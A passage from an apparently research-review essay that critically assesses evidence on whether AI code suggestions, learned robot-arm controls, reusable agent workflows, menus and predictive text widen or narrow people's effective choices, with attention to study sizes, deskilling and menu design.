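This argument requires the model's probabilities to be close to the programmer's own. It also estimates the uncertainty from the one continuation that somebody wrote, although the formula requires an average over everything they might have written. The inequality shows that a predictable token can't have much influence, but it doesn't show that an unpredictable one has any. An odd word in a comment, for example, may be unpredictable even though nothing later depends on it. The total on the left of the threshold rule also grows with every token, so a long enough stretch will cross the threshold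 even if it contains no real decision.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was a language model with Empower training (η = 4), and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 people (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant (p = 0.015, consistent with a one-sided test). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

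People accepted the Empower assistant's suggestions at a 31% higher rate than the other assistant's (8.1% compared with 6.2%) and deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion. But the Empower assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. Multiplying the average number of suggestions by the acceptance rate gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, at 44 characters compared with 82. So people preferred an assistant that probably wrote less of their code, and they may have liked the shorter suggestions more than the choice of where to stop. The reported results cover preference, acceptance and deletion, but not whether people got further with the problem.

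The simulations did measure success. A second language model played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. These runs used the stricter threshold of 0.32. The table gives the share of 554 competition problems solved:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Best rival of any kind |
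|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but only one comparison comes close to that figure. It pairs the Llama-3.1-8B assistant with the Llama-3.3-70B programmer and compares Empower with an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens. The gain over the next-best method in the same row is 66%, and with Qwen3-8B and the same programmer it is 10%.

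Acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness. The Llama programmer accepted more of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but solved fewer problems with that assistant. The simulations show that Empower is a better assistant than the others tested, but they don't show how much it adds to what the programmer could do alone, because none of the comparisons includes a programmer working without an assistant.

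### Predictable to whom?

Text that a language model can easily predict isn't necessarily a unit for the person writing it. A programmer may think in steps such as "read the grid" and "move the player", but the threshold can end a suggestion in the middle of a line. The robot programs that Correa and colleagues collected suggest that people don't choose their units only to get the shortest description. A useful test would compare Empower's stopping points with the boundaries of the programmer's own subroutines, keeping the average length the same.

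A choice that is predictable on average can also be wrong for an unusual user. Suppose that at some point in a program, 95 programmers in 100 sort a list in ascending order and five sort it in descending order. If the model's probabilities match, the common choice adds only 0.07 bits towards the threshold, so training examples from the 95 will usually continue past that choice. The rare choice adds 4.3 bits, so examples from the five stop just before it. The assistant is trained on 19 times as many examples that continue as examples that stop, so it will mostly suggest ascending order to everyone. The five can still type what they want, but they have to read and reject the suggestion first. If they accept it without noticing, their program will sort the list in the wrong order.

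The simulations could not reveal this problem because the same language model wrote the training programs and later simulated the programmer. Each assistant had therefore learned from its only user's code.

Predictability also doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. A line that deletes the old copy of a file may be easy to predict, yet it may be the line the programmer most wants to check.

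### Steering a robot arm with a joystick

People who can't use their own arms sometimes eat using a robot arm that they steer with a joystick. The joystick moves in two dimensions, but the arm may have seven joints, so the joystick usually has several modes. For example, it moves the hand across the table in one mode and tilts the fork in another. This lets the person make a wide range of movements, but cutting a piece of tofu can take several mode changes.

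In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) replaced the modes with controls learned from demonstrations. Someone first guides the arm through movements such as reaching, stabbing and scooping. A neural network then learns to turn the positions of the joystick and the arm into a movement of all seven joints. When the arm is near the tofu, pushing the joystick one way might stab it and pushing another way might cut it.

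Eleven people without disabilities used these controls to combine the ingredients of a simplified apple pie. They finished faster and moved the joystick less than when they steered the robot's hand directly, but they did not clearly prefer either method. The network had learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations.

Losey and colleagues also tested the system with two disabled men who had two and three years' experience with robot arms. A dessert task took each of them more than five minutes with direct control and less than two with the new system. In these trials the robot also steered itself towards the food it predicted the person wanted, so the learned controls alone don't explain the time saved. One of the men found the joystick directions a little confusing at first, but "really, really intuitive" after a minute or two.

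Learned controls can take movements away, whereas a macro leaves the old buttons in place. At any moment, the joystick can produce only a two-dimensional subset of the movements that seven joints allow, and the demonstrations determine which subset. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes the learned movements as replicating those in the training data. A person whose robot arm was trained only on eating movements might be unable to wave to a friend. Keeping the old control modes available would prevent this.

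The controls also have to match what the person expects. In another experiment by Losey and colleagues, ten people said which joystick direction they would use for a few sample movements, and the system adjusted its controls to their answers. When it learned from those answers alone, some people got stuck because no joystick position moved the arm the way they wanted. When it also assumed some general expectations, such as that reversing the joystick should reverse the movement, people finished faster and spent less time undoing their own actions.

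Of the cases here, the two disabled men's gains show most clearly that grouping can widen what people can do. The movements were physically possible before, but took so long that eating this way was hard work.

### Workflows that an AI agent can reuse

Someone whose remote control has 12 macros has to find the right one. An AI agent can do the searching, so the person only has to say what they want.

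*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) describes a system that turns ordinary requests into programs for a simulated robot. It begins with five basic functions. After each successful program, it looks for sequences that recur in the user's history and stores them as macros, such as one that picks up an object and puts it on a plate. A language model decides when to use them. Twelve people with little or no programming experience tried this system and a plain language model. When they rearranged objects on a table, 92% succeeded with the system and 50% with the plain model. They needed an average of 1.9 requests with the system and 5.8 with the plain model.

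However, the full system also had a second language model that checked each program and sent it back for revision, and separate tests suggest that this checking accounts for most of the improvement. On requests with several steps, such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the plain model succeeded 2% of the time. Adding macros alone raised this to 4%, adding the checker alone raised it to 98%, and adding both raised it to 100%. The macros roughly halved the length of the programs, from 10.4 function calls to 5.5. On requests about spatial relations, the checker alone succeeded 76% of the time, but the checker and macros together succeeded only 40% of the time.

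Another approach is to let people show the agent how they do a task. *ALLOY* (2025) describes a system that records a person's actions in a web browser and turns them into an editable workflow. In a study with 12 people, the first attempt gave a satisfactory result in nine cases, compared with seven when people wrote a prompt and ten when they built a workflow by hand. With so few people, these differences don't show that one method is better. All 12 then adapted their recorded workflow to a similar task within two attempts, but nobody tried the similar task with the other methods.

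The best evidence on familiarity is *From Review to Reuse* (2026). Wu, Wang and colleagues gave 20 regular users of AI agents a completed task and then a slightly different one. For the second task, people edited either a diagram of the steps the agent had taken or the earlier prompt. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with the prompt. The differences in success, completion time and rated difficulty were not significant.

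Preferences varied with experience. Of the seven people who had recently used workflow software, six preferred to edit the diagram and one said it depended. Among the other 13, three preferred the diagram, six preferred the prompt and four said it depended. Five of these 13 mentioned the effort of learning how the diagram worked. This fits the arithmetic of the remote control, where a macro helps most if its user already thinks in the macro's units. But the subgroups are small, and people who like workflows are more likely to have used them before.

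### When conditions change halfway

The longer a macro runs, the more likely it is that something will change before it finishes. With a 5% chance of a change at each step, at least one change will occur in 40% of a ten-step macro's runs. A simple recording repeats the same steps despite the change, and even a temporally extended action can handle a change only if it has a stored response to it.

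Liu, Sra and colleagues (2025), in *ReUseIt*, measured how much those responses are worth to AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, where pages and menus often differ from one visit to the next. Across 15 kinds of task, the agent's success rate depended on what it had to work from:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The request only | 24.2% |
| A record of one successful run | 41.4% |
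| A general plan | 48.6% |
| A workflow with checks, but no stored remedies | 50.1% |
| A workflow with checks and stored remedies | 70.1% |

The checks alerted the agent when a page was not in the expected state, and the remedies specified what to do next. Without the remedies, the agent tended to repeat its mistake. Another AI model judged most of the runs, and its verdicts matched a human judge's on 78% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

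For each of the six tasks in a separate user study, the agent needed about 20 practice runs to build a workflow. These runs took 15 to 53 minutes in total, while the task itself takes one to three minutes. Nine people reviewed recordings of the agent at work and found its messages more helpful when it had used these workflows, because the workflows' checks showed them where the agent had gone wrong.

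A macro can also be wrong for its setting from the start. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites tests of skills, which are packaged instructions for coding agents. In those tests, which measured agents rather than people, the skills brought limited gains, and some results were worse where a skill conflicted with the project.

People need to notice when a macro has failed, which is hard from the result alone. In the study by Wu, Wang and colleagues, every completed task contained an error. People who saw only the conversation and the output judged the task correctly in 7 of 23 sessions. With the diagram as well, they did so in 15 of 23. The diagram helped most when a step was missing or led to the wrong place, and least when the agent had misread a fact. Saving decisions can therefore create new checking work, which the count of decisions on the remote control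 leaves out.

Small corrections are another weak point. In the robot study by Woods and Seifi, the plain model did slightly better on only one task, feeding a person, with 75% success compared with 67%. The task often needed small adjustments near the end, and quick single commands suited these better than another round of planning.

Other people may also lose options. In simulated grid worlds, Yang and colleagues found that an assistant serving one user reduced a bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the set-up.

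### Losing the skill

A person who lets a macro do the steps gets less practice at them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the decay, through disuse, of a skill someone used to have. The obvious remedy is to resume practicing. Someone who never learned the skill has a different problem, because they have no earlier ability to restore.

Experiments have found short-term effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading task in which 85 people had help from an AI system and 83 did not. After the researchers removed the help, the people who had used it skipped more of the remaining problems and solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others. Everyone in the analysis had solved a test problem beforehand. But the remaining problems came straight after the help ended, so the lower scores may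 partly reflect annoyance at losing it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study of logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This is limited evidence that the help caused the decline, because people who ask for help may be worse at the puzzles to begin with. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 software engineers, in which those with AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code and were not significantly more efficient.

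There is less evidence about experienced professionals. The best-known study is of doctors looking for growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Brainrot* treats this as clear evidence of harm, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and related measures did not fall significantly.

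How much a lost skill matters depends on how often the person has to manage without the tool. Suppose the loss is 13 percentage points, as in the reading task, and the tool is unavailable one time in 20. The person then loses an average of about 0.65 points across all occasions, so a tool that raises their success rate by just 0.7 points whenever it works makes up for the loss. This calculation treats all occasions as equally important, so it would be badly wrong for a doctor or pilot whose tool tends to fail in emergencies, when the skill matters most.

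## Do menus and other structured choices widen what a person can do?

Unlike a macro, which removes some decisions, a menu splits one decision into smaller ones. A menu for the 64 lighting settings first shows eight scenes, then the eight variants of whichever scene the owner opens, while a flat list shows all 64 settings at once. The owner can reach the same settings either way, so the menu widens their effective options only if it helps them find the right setting faster or more reliably.

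### The Hick-Hyman law

Designers often defend menus like this with a law from the psychology of reaction time. In 1952 William Hick published experiments in which one of up to ten lamps lit up every five seconds, and a person pressed the key that belonged to it. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later, Ray Hyman showed that it also depended on how likely each signal was. For n equally likely alternatives, the Hick-Hyman law is

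T = a + b log₂ n.

Here a is a fixed time for each response, and b is the time per bit, about 0.2 seconds in Hick's experiment. If some alternatives are more likely than others, the average number of bits, Σ p log₂(1/p), replaces log₂ n.

If the fixed time is also 0.2 seconds, choosing from the flat list takes 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.4 seconds. Each step of the menu takes 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8 seconds, so the two steps take 1.6 seconds. The menu takes longer because it adds a second fixed time. The time for the bits is 1.2 seconds either way, because log₂ 64 = log₂ 8 + log₂ 8.

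So Hick's law gives no reason to split up a long list, although many design guides cite it for that purpose. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* with a website that sells 32 cars. Choosing from a single page takes a + 5b. If the site sorts the cars by colour onto four pages, a shopper picks a colour and then a car, which takes 2a + 5b. If the site spreads the cars over four pages at random, the shopper goes through 2.5 pages on average, which takes 2.5a + 7.5b.

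The law does predict that habits save time. If the owner chooses from eight favourite settings 80% of the time, each choice carries 4.3 bits of information on average instead of 6, and the flat list would take about 1.1 seconds instead of 1.4.

This seems to support the rate-distortion models, and Liu and Gershman mention the law as one reason to apply information theory to choice. In Hick's task, a person who makes no mistakes has a policy complexity equal to the number of bits in the signal, so under the law a more complex policy takes longer to carry out. But the time per bit varies widely. Liu, Gori and colleagues describe one study in which it fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds after two months of practice. In another, after more than 75,000 trials, people responded almost as fast to 1,023 alternatives as to 31. When the signal and the response correspond naturally, as when people read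 digits aloud, the number of alternatives hardly matters even without practice at the task.

Most interfaces are of this natural kind. When Liu and colleagues re-analysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen, they found that selection time rose by 4 to 32 milliseconds per bit. At those rates, six bits add at most a fifth of a second. The law is best established for choices of one to four bits, so applying it to 64 settings, or six bits, goes beyond that range. In Hick's experiment, people pressed the key indicated by a lamp, whereas the owner of the lights has to work out what they want and then find it.

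### Reading the labels

Finding the right entry usually takes much longer than reacting to it. Miller and Remington (2004), in *Modeling Information Navigation*, estimate that a person takes 0.25 seconds to read and judge a label, and 0.5 seconds to select one and take in the next page. They chose these times to fit an earlier menu experiment. The table applies them to the lighting settings, assuming that the owner reads labels one at a time, stops at the right one, and never picks a wrong group:

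| Layout | Time by the Hick-Hyman law | Labels read, on average | Time when reading each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of 64 | 1.4 seconds | 32.5 | 8.6 seconds |
| Two steps of 8 | 1.6 seconds | 9 | 3.3 seconds |
| Three steps of 4 | 1.8 seconds | 7.5 | 3.4 seconds |
| Six steps of 2 | 2.4 seconds | 9 | 5.3 seconds |

Grouping now saves more than five seconds, because the owner doesn't read the labels for the variants of seven scenes. The bit count leaves out this saving. The table also gives a reason to reject the six-question panel that a power-maximising assistant might prefer, since each extra step takes time even when the question is easy.

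Experiments with 64-item menus roughly agree, including several reviewed in *Web Page Design* (Larson and Czerwinski, 1998). In 1981, D. Miller compared these same four layouts and found that two steps of eight choices each gave the fastest searches and the fewest errors. Kiger later found no reliable difference among that layout, four groups of 16, and 16 groups of four.

But the flat list in Miller's experiment was in random order. Snowberry, Parkinson and Sisson repeated the comparison in 1983 and added a flat list that grouped related entries. People were faster and more accurate with this list than with the stepped menus, even after practice. They had no such advantage with the random list. So a person can benefit from groups without opening them one at a time. For the lights, this would mean a single panel with all 64 buttons under eight headings.

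Order can do the same job as headings. Landauer and Nachbar (1985) had people find a number or a word among 4,096 by touching ranges on a screen, such as 1–2,048 and 2,049–4,096. Each screen divided the remaining range into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts. With b parts per screen, the time for one screen fitted

T = k + c log b.

With logarithms to base 2, reaching one item takes 12/log₂ b screens, so the total time is

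12k / log₂ b + 12c.

The second term is the same for every layout. The first term falls from 12k with two parts per screen to 3k with 16 parts, so the broadest screens were the fastest. People already knew numerical and alphabetical order, so they didn't have to read every entry.

The logarithm in this result comes from moving as well as deciding. Screens with more parts had smaller targets, which take people longer to touch. Landauer and Nachbar attribute the formula to deciding and then moving. Liu and colleagues point out that any search that keeps dividing the remaining items can produce a logarithm, so finding one is not enough to confirm the Hick-Hyman law.

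### Deep menus and broad ones

A menu with many levels can become much slower to use when it has more items and less obvious categories. Larson and Czerwinski asked 19 experienced web users to find encyclopedia entries among 512 links. One version of the site had three levels, with eight links on each page. The other two versions had two levels; one had 16 categories of 32 entries and the other had 32 categories of 16. Each person did eight searches in each version.

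| Layout | Average time | Searches abandoned after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 58 seconds | 9 |
| 32 × 16 | 46 seconds | 3 |
| 16 × 32 | 36 seconds | 2 |

The three-level version was significantly slower than the other two, which did not differ significantly. Every version requires log₂ 512 = 9 bits, which takes less than two seconds at Hick's 0.2 seconds per bit, so nearly all of the time went into something else. One likely cause of the extra time is that people got lost. Larson and Czerwinski measured how far people strayed from the shortest path and found that they got lost most often in the three-level version.

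Three levels of eight should have done well if people read labels one at a time and always chose correctly. Miller and Remington attribute the difference to how clear the labels were. In their simulation, a user reads links in turn, opens any that look promising enough, and goes back if the page is wrong. When all the labels were clear, the three-level site was slightly faster than the two-level ones. When the category labels were ambiguous enough, the three-level site took 62 seconds, compared with 43 and 35 for the two-level sites. These figures are close to the human times, but Miller and Remington chose the amount of ambiguity that gave the best match.

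An extra menu level gives people another chance to choose wrongly, and a mistake near the top is hard to recognise. Someone who opens the wrong main category may search several of its subcategories before giving up. A similar problem occurs in the strict hierarchy of Gottwald and Braun's call centre, where a skilled colleague could not correct a bad first sort.

Miller and Remington tested the explanation with 45 students, who looked for eight products on a department store's website. Some students used a three-level site with about six main categories, six subcategories in each and 13 products in each subcategory. Others used a two-level site that listed all 37 subcategories on the first page. Students found a birdbath, which had clear labels, in an average of 10 seconds on the three-level site and 45 seconds on the two-level site. A tripod grill, which had ambiguous labels, took 148 seconds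 on the three-level site and 92 seconds on the two-level site.

Two other products showed no significant difference. Miller and Remington then compared each student's easiest searches, those with the fewest clicks, with the hardest. The easiest took an average of 12 seconds with three levels and 17 with two, while the hardest took 147 seconds with three levels and 99 with two. The number of clicks depends on the layout as well as the labels, so this comparison separates their effects less well than one that fixes the products beforehand, but the two analyses agree.

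In *Time Stress Effects on Two Menu Selection Systems*, Wallace, Anderson and Shneiderman tested inexperienced users with and without time stress and found that a broad, shallow menu was faster than a narrow, deep one. Time stress made people slower and less accurate. For the lights, this is a reason not to break the choice into many small steps just because the owner has little time.

### Whose categories?

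Whether a label is clear depends on who reads it. Miller and Remington had judged a handlebar bag easy to find under sporting goods, but many students looked under hardware first, even though the store's sporting goods label was accurate.

Suppose the menu for the lights follows the owner's own scenes, so the owner always opens the right group. By the same estimates of reading and selecting times, each choice then takes 3.3 seconds. With a manufacturer's menu sorted by colour temperature, the owner sometimes opens a wrong group, reads its eight labels and goes back, which adds about three seconds each time. If the owner opens an average of 1.8 wrong groups per choice, the menu is no faster than the flat list in random order. An owner who had no idea which of the eight groups to open would try 3.5 wrong ones on average.

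Miller and Remington's data suggest that the match between a menu's labels and the person using it matters more than the menu's shape. For each product, they averaged three judges' ratings of how likely each label was to lead to it. These averages explained 58% of the variation in search times across products and layouts. However, Miller and Remington were two of the judges, and the ratings measured how well the labels suited people in general. Neither their experiment nor Larson and Czerwinski's gave people a menu built from their own groupings, so the benefit of such a menu can so far only be calculated.

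Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure accounts for a different kind of clarity. In their model, the person expects the assistant to respond in the worst way that its past commitments allow. The assistant can therefore raise the person's power by labelling its buttons and committing to follow the labels. This rewards honest labels, but a correctly labelled button can still be in a group where the owner would never look.

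Practice should reduce the penalty, because people learn where things are. Bailly, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling How Menu Search Strategies Develop with Experience*, used eye-tracking records to infer whether people read down a menu, looked around at random, or looked straight to where they expected the item. In menus of 16 items, looking straight to the expected place became more common with practice, but usually no strategy accounted for more than about 60% of searches. This part of the analysis covered only nine people.

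Direct looks were common at the start in alphabetical menus (45%) and in menus that grouped related items (40%), compared with 12% in unordered ones. People had not yet seen where the items were, so they were probably guessing where an item ought to be. A familiar grouping therefore gives a new user some of the benefit of practice. Conversely, an owner who has used the manufacturer's menu for a year may have little to gain from changing it.

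### Can there be too many options?

Besides being slow to search, a long list may discourage people from choosing at all. The best-known evidence is a pair of experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. At a tasting table in a grocery store, 30% of the shoppers who saw six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In a laboratory, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from six (5.5 compared with 6.3 on a seven-point scale). When offered chocolates or money as payment, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six.

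Later attempts to repeat these results often failed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that larger assortments did no harm in a version of the jam study at a German supermarket or in laboratory studies with chocolates and jelly beans. They then combined the results of 50 experiments, which had 5,036 participants in total. The small assortments had seven options on average and the large ones had 34. The average effect was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between studies.

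Larger assortments can do harm in some conditions and good in others even when their average effect is zero. Experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues review suggest that people who already know what they like are more satisfied with a larger assortment, while people who don't know the products well are more likely to be harmed by one. In their own analysis, they found several conditions that might be necessary for choice overload but none that was enough to produce it.

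Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman reached a different conclusion in *Choice Overload* (2015), which analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They found more overload when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or people wanted to keep effort low. After they allowed for these conditions, the overall effect of assortment size was significant. The two analyses conflict less than they appear to, because both found that the number of options by itself predicts little. The later one gives a better idea of when it matters.

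Snowberry and colleagues' two flat lists both had 64 entries, but people did well with one and badly with the other. No formula based on the number of entries alone can explain that difference, which is a problem for any model that predicts a single best menu size. Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gave a best size of about 19 settings at β = 3, depends only on how reliably the person chooses and how much the measure favours reliability.

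Heitzig and Potham allow β to depend on the situation, so a designer could give each layout its own β. A longer list would then score higher under the formula when it has headings or when its user has had practice. But the designer would first have to measure β for each layout and person, and those measurements would already show which layout worked better.

Overload studies are also a poor test of the formula, because they mostly measure whether people choose something and how satisfied they are with it. A shopper who leaves without buying jam may have been able to find a good one. To test how a list changes people's effective options, an experiment would have to give them a goal, or ask them for one in advance, and check how often they reach it.

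### How groups steer a choice

A menu can also change what people choose without removing any options. When people divide something among several groups, they tend to give each group a similar share, so the result depends on how the options are grouped. This is called partition dependence.

Suppose the owner wants to save 15 settings as favourites and spreads them evenly over the groups the panel lists. If the groups are reading, films and dinners, each gets five settings. If the panel instead splits dinners into family meals, guests and candlelight, each of the five groups gets three, so dinners get nine in total.

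Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, found this tendency when people divided money among recipients, spread experiences over time and picked items from a menu. It was stronger in people with weak preferences between the options. People do not usually split things perfectly evenly, so the nine dinner settings are an extreme case.

The default-policy formula can produce the same pattern if the owner's default gives every group on the screen the same probability and divides it equally among the group's settings. With eight scenes of eight settings each, every setting has a default probability of 1 in 64. If the designer splits the dinner scene into four pairs, there are 11 groups, so each dinner setting has a default probability of 1 in 22 and every other setting has 1 in 88.

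| How the owner chooses | Wants a dinner setting, gets it | Wants another setting, gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight equal scenes, β = 3 | 24% | 24% |
| Dinner split into four, β = 3 | 49% | 19% |
| Eight equal scenes, β = 6 | 86% | 86% |
| Dinner split into four, β = 6 | 95% | 82% |

A larger β has the same effect here as a stronger preference, so the new grouping matters less to people who care more, as Fox and colleagues found. With β = 3, the split raises the owner's power from 1.90 to 1.96 bits. An assistant that measured only this total would record a small improvement, even though the split made the panel harder to use for 56 of its 64 settings.

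The measure also takes each possible want as given, so it would miss any influence the menu has on what a person wants. An owner might save nine dinner settings because the screen has three dinner groups. They would get every setting they asked for, but the high success rate would not show whether the grouping helped to form the wish.

### Suggestions that make writing alike

The few likely next words that a phone keyboard suggests are a very small menu. Users can ignore it and type anything, but it can still influence what they write. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 109 people to write captions for pictures. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions with fewer words that the system had not predicted. They also typed faster, though fast typists gained less speed.

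Longer suggestions from a language model can affect style and content too. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about cultural topics. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles and gave the American participants larger gains in efficiency.

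Both experiments compared writing with suggestions to writing without them, so the suggestions probably caused the differences. The experiments are weaker evidence that people lost options, because every participant could still type any word. Someone who accepts a common phrase may also be happy with it, and a shorter caption might be better than a longer one.

The difference between the two countries is harder to dismiss. If suggestions only saved typing, a tool that suits everyone should help everyone about equally. A writer whose phrases the model rarely predicts has to reject more suggestions or accept less accurate ones, like the programmer who wants to sort a list in descending order when most don't. Such a writer might have more effective options with a blank page, at least for the text they most want to write.

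### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard against a menu that leaves things out is an "other" entry. It restores empowerment, because the owner can reach all 64 settings again. Whether people use it depends on whether they think of the settings it leads to.

An experiment on judgement suggests that people often underestimate what a menu leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each would be the cause. When the researchers removed some of the reasons, people should have moved the share for those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. By the same reasoning, someone who sees eight options and an "other" button will probably underestimate how much the button offers. This is indirect evidence about menus, because the people in the experiment were estimating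 frequencies, not choosing for themselves.

Showing the full list has better support. In Snowberry and colleagues' study, people were faster and more accurate with a flat list that kept related entries together than with stepped menus, so showing all the entries may not slow people down at all when there are 64 of them. It may not work for thousands of entries, which would not fit on a screen.

If the full list has to sit behind a button, it is most useful to someone who doesn't know where to look. Suppose the owner has opened one wrong scene and has no idea which of the other seven is right. Using the earlier reading times, opening more scenes would take about 11.1 seconds on average, while switching to the flat list would take about 9.1 seconds. An owner who expects to find the right scene on the next try is better off staying with the menu.

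A designer could also list a setting under every heading where people might look for it. Larson and Czerwinski's site had no such cross-references, and they warned participants that a sensible route might not lead to the target. But duplicates make every group longer, so they are most useful for items like the handlebar bag, which many people look for in the same wrong place.

Varying the groups would prevent any one grouping from steering a person every time, but people rely on knowing where things are. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* reports two studies in which changing a menu significantly increased search times, by an amount that varied with how well people knew the menu. The system it describes weighs the long-term benefit of a change against the disruption before making it. An assistant that rearranged the lighting panel every evening would therefore keep people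 from learning to look quickly and directly at the control they want.

A button that switches between two or three fixed groupings would avoid most of the disruption, because the settings in each grouping would stay where the owner had learned to find them. The owner could look for a setting by scene most evenings and by colour when the scene names didn't help.

An assistant could also use the second grouping as a test before treating past choices as evidence of what the owner likes. If the owner saves nine dinner settings when the screen has three dinner groups and five when it has one, neither number is a reliable measure of how much they care about dinners. If they save about the same number both times, the assistant has better reason to think the number reflects their preferences rather than the grouping.
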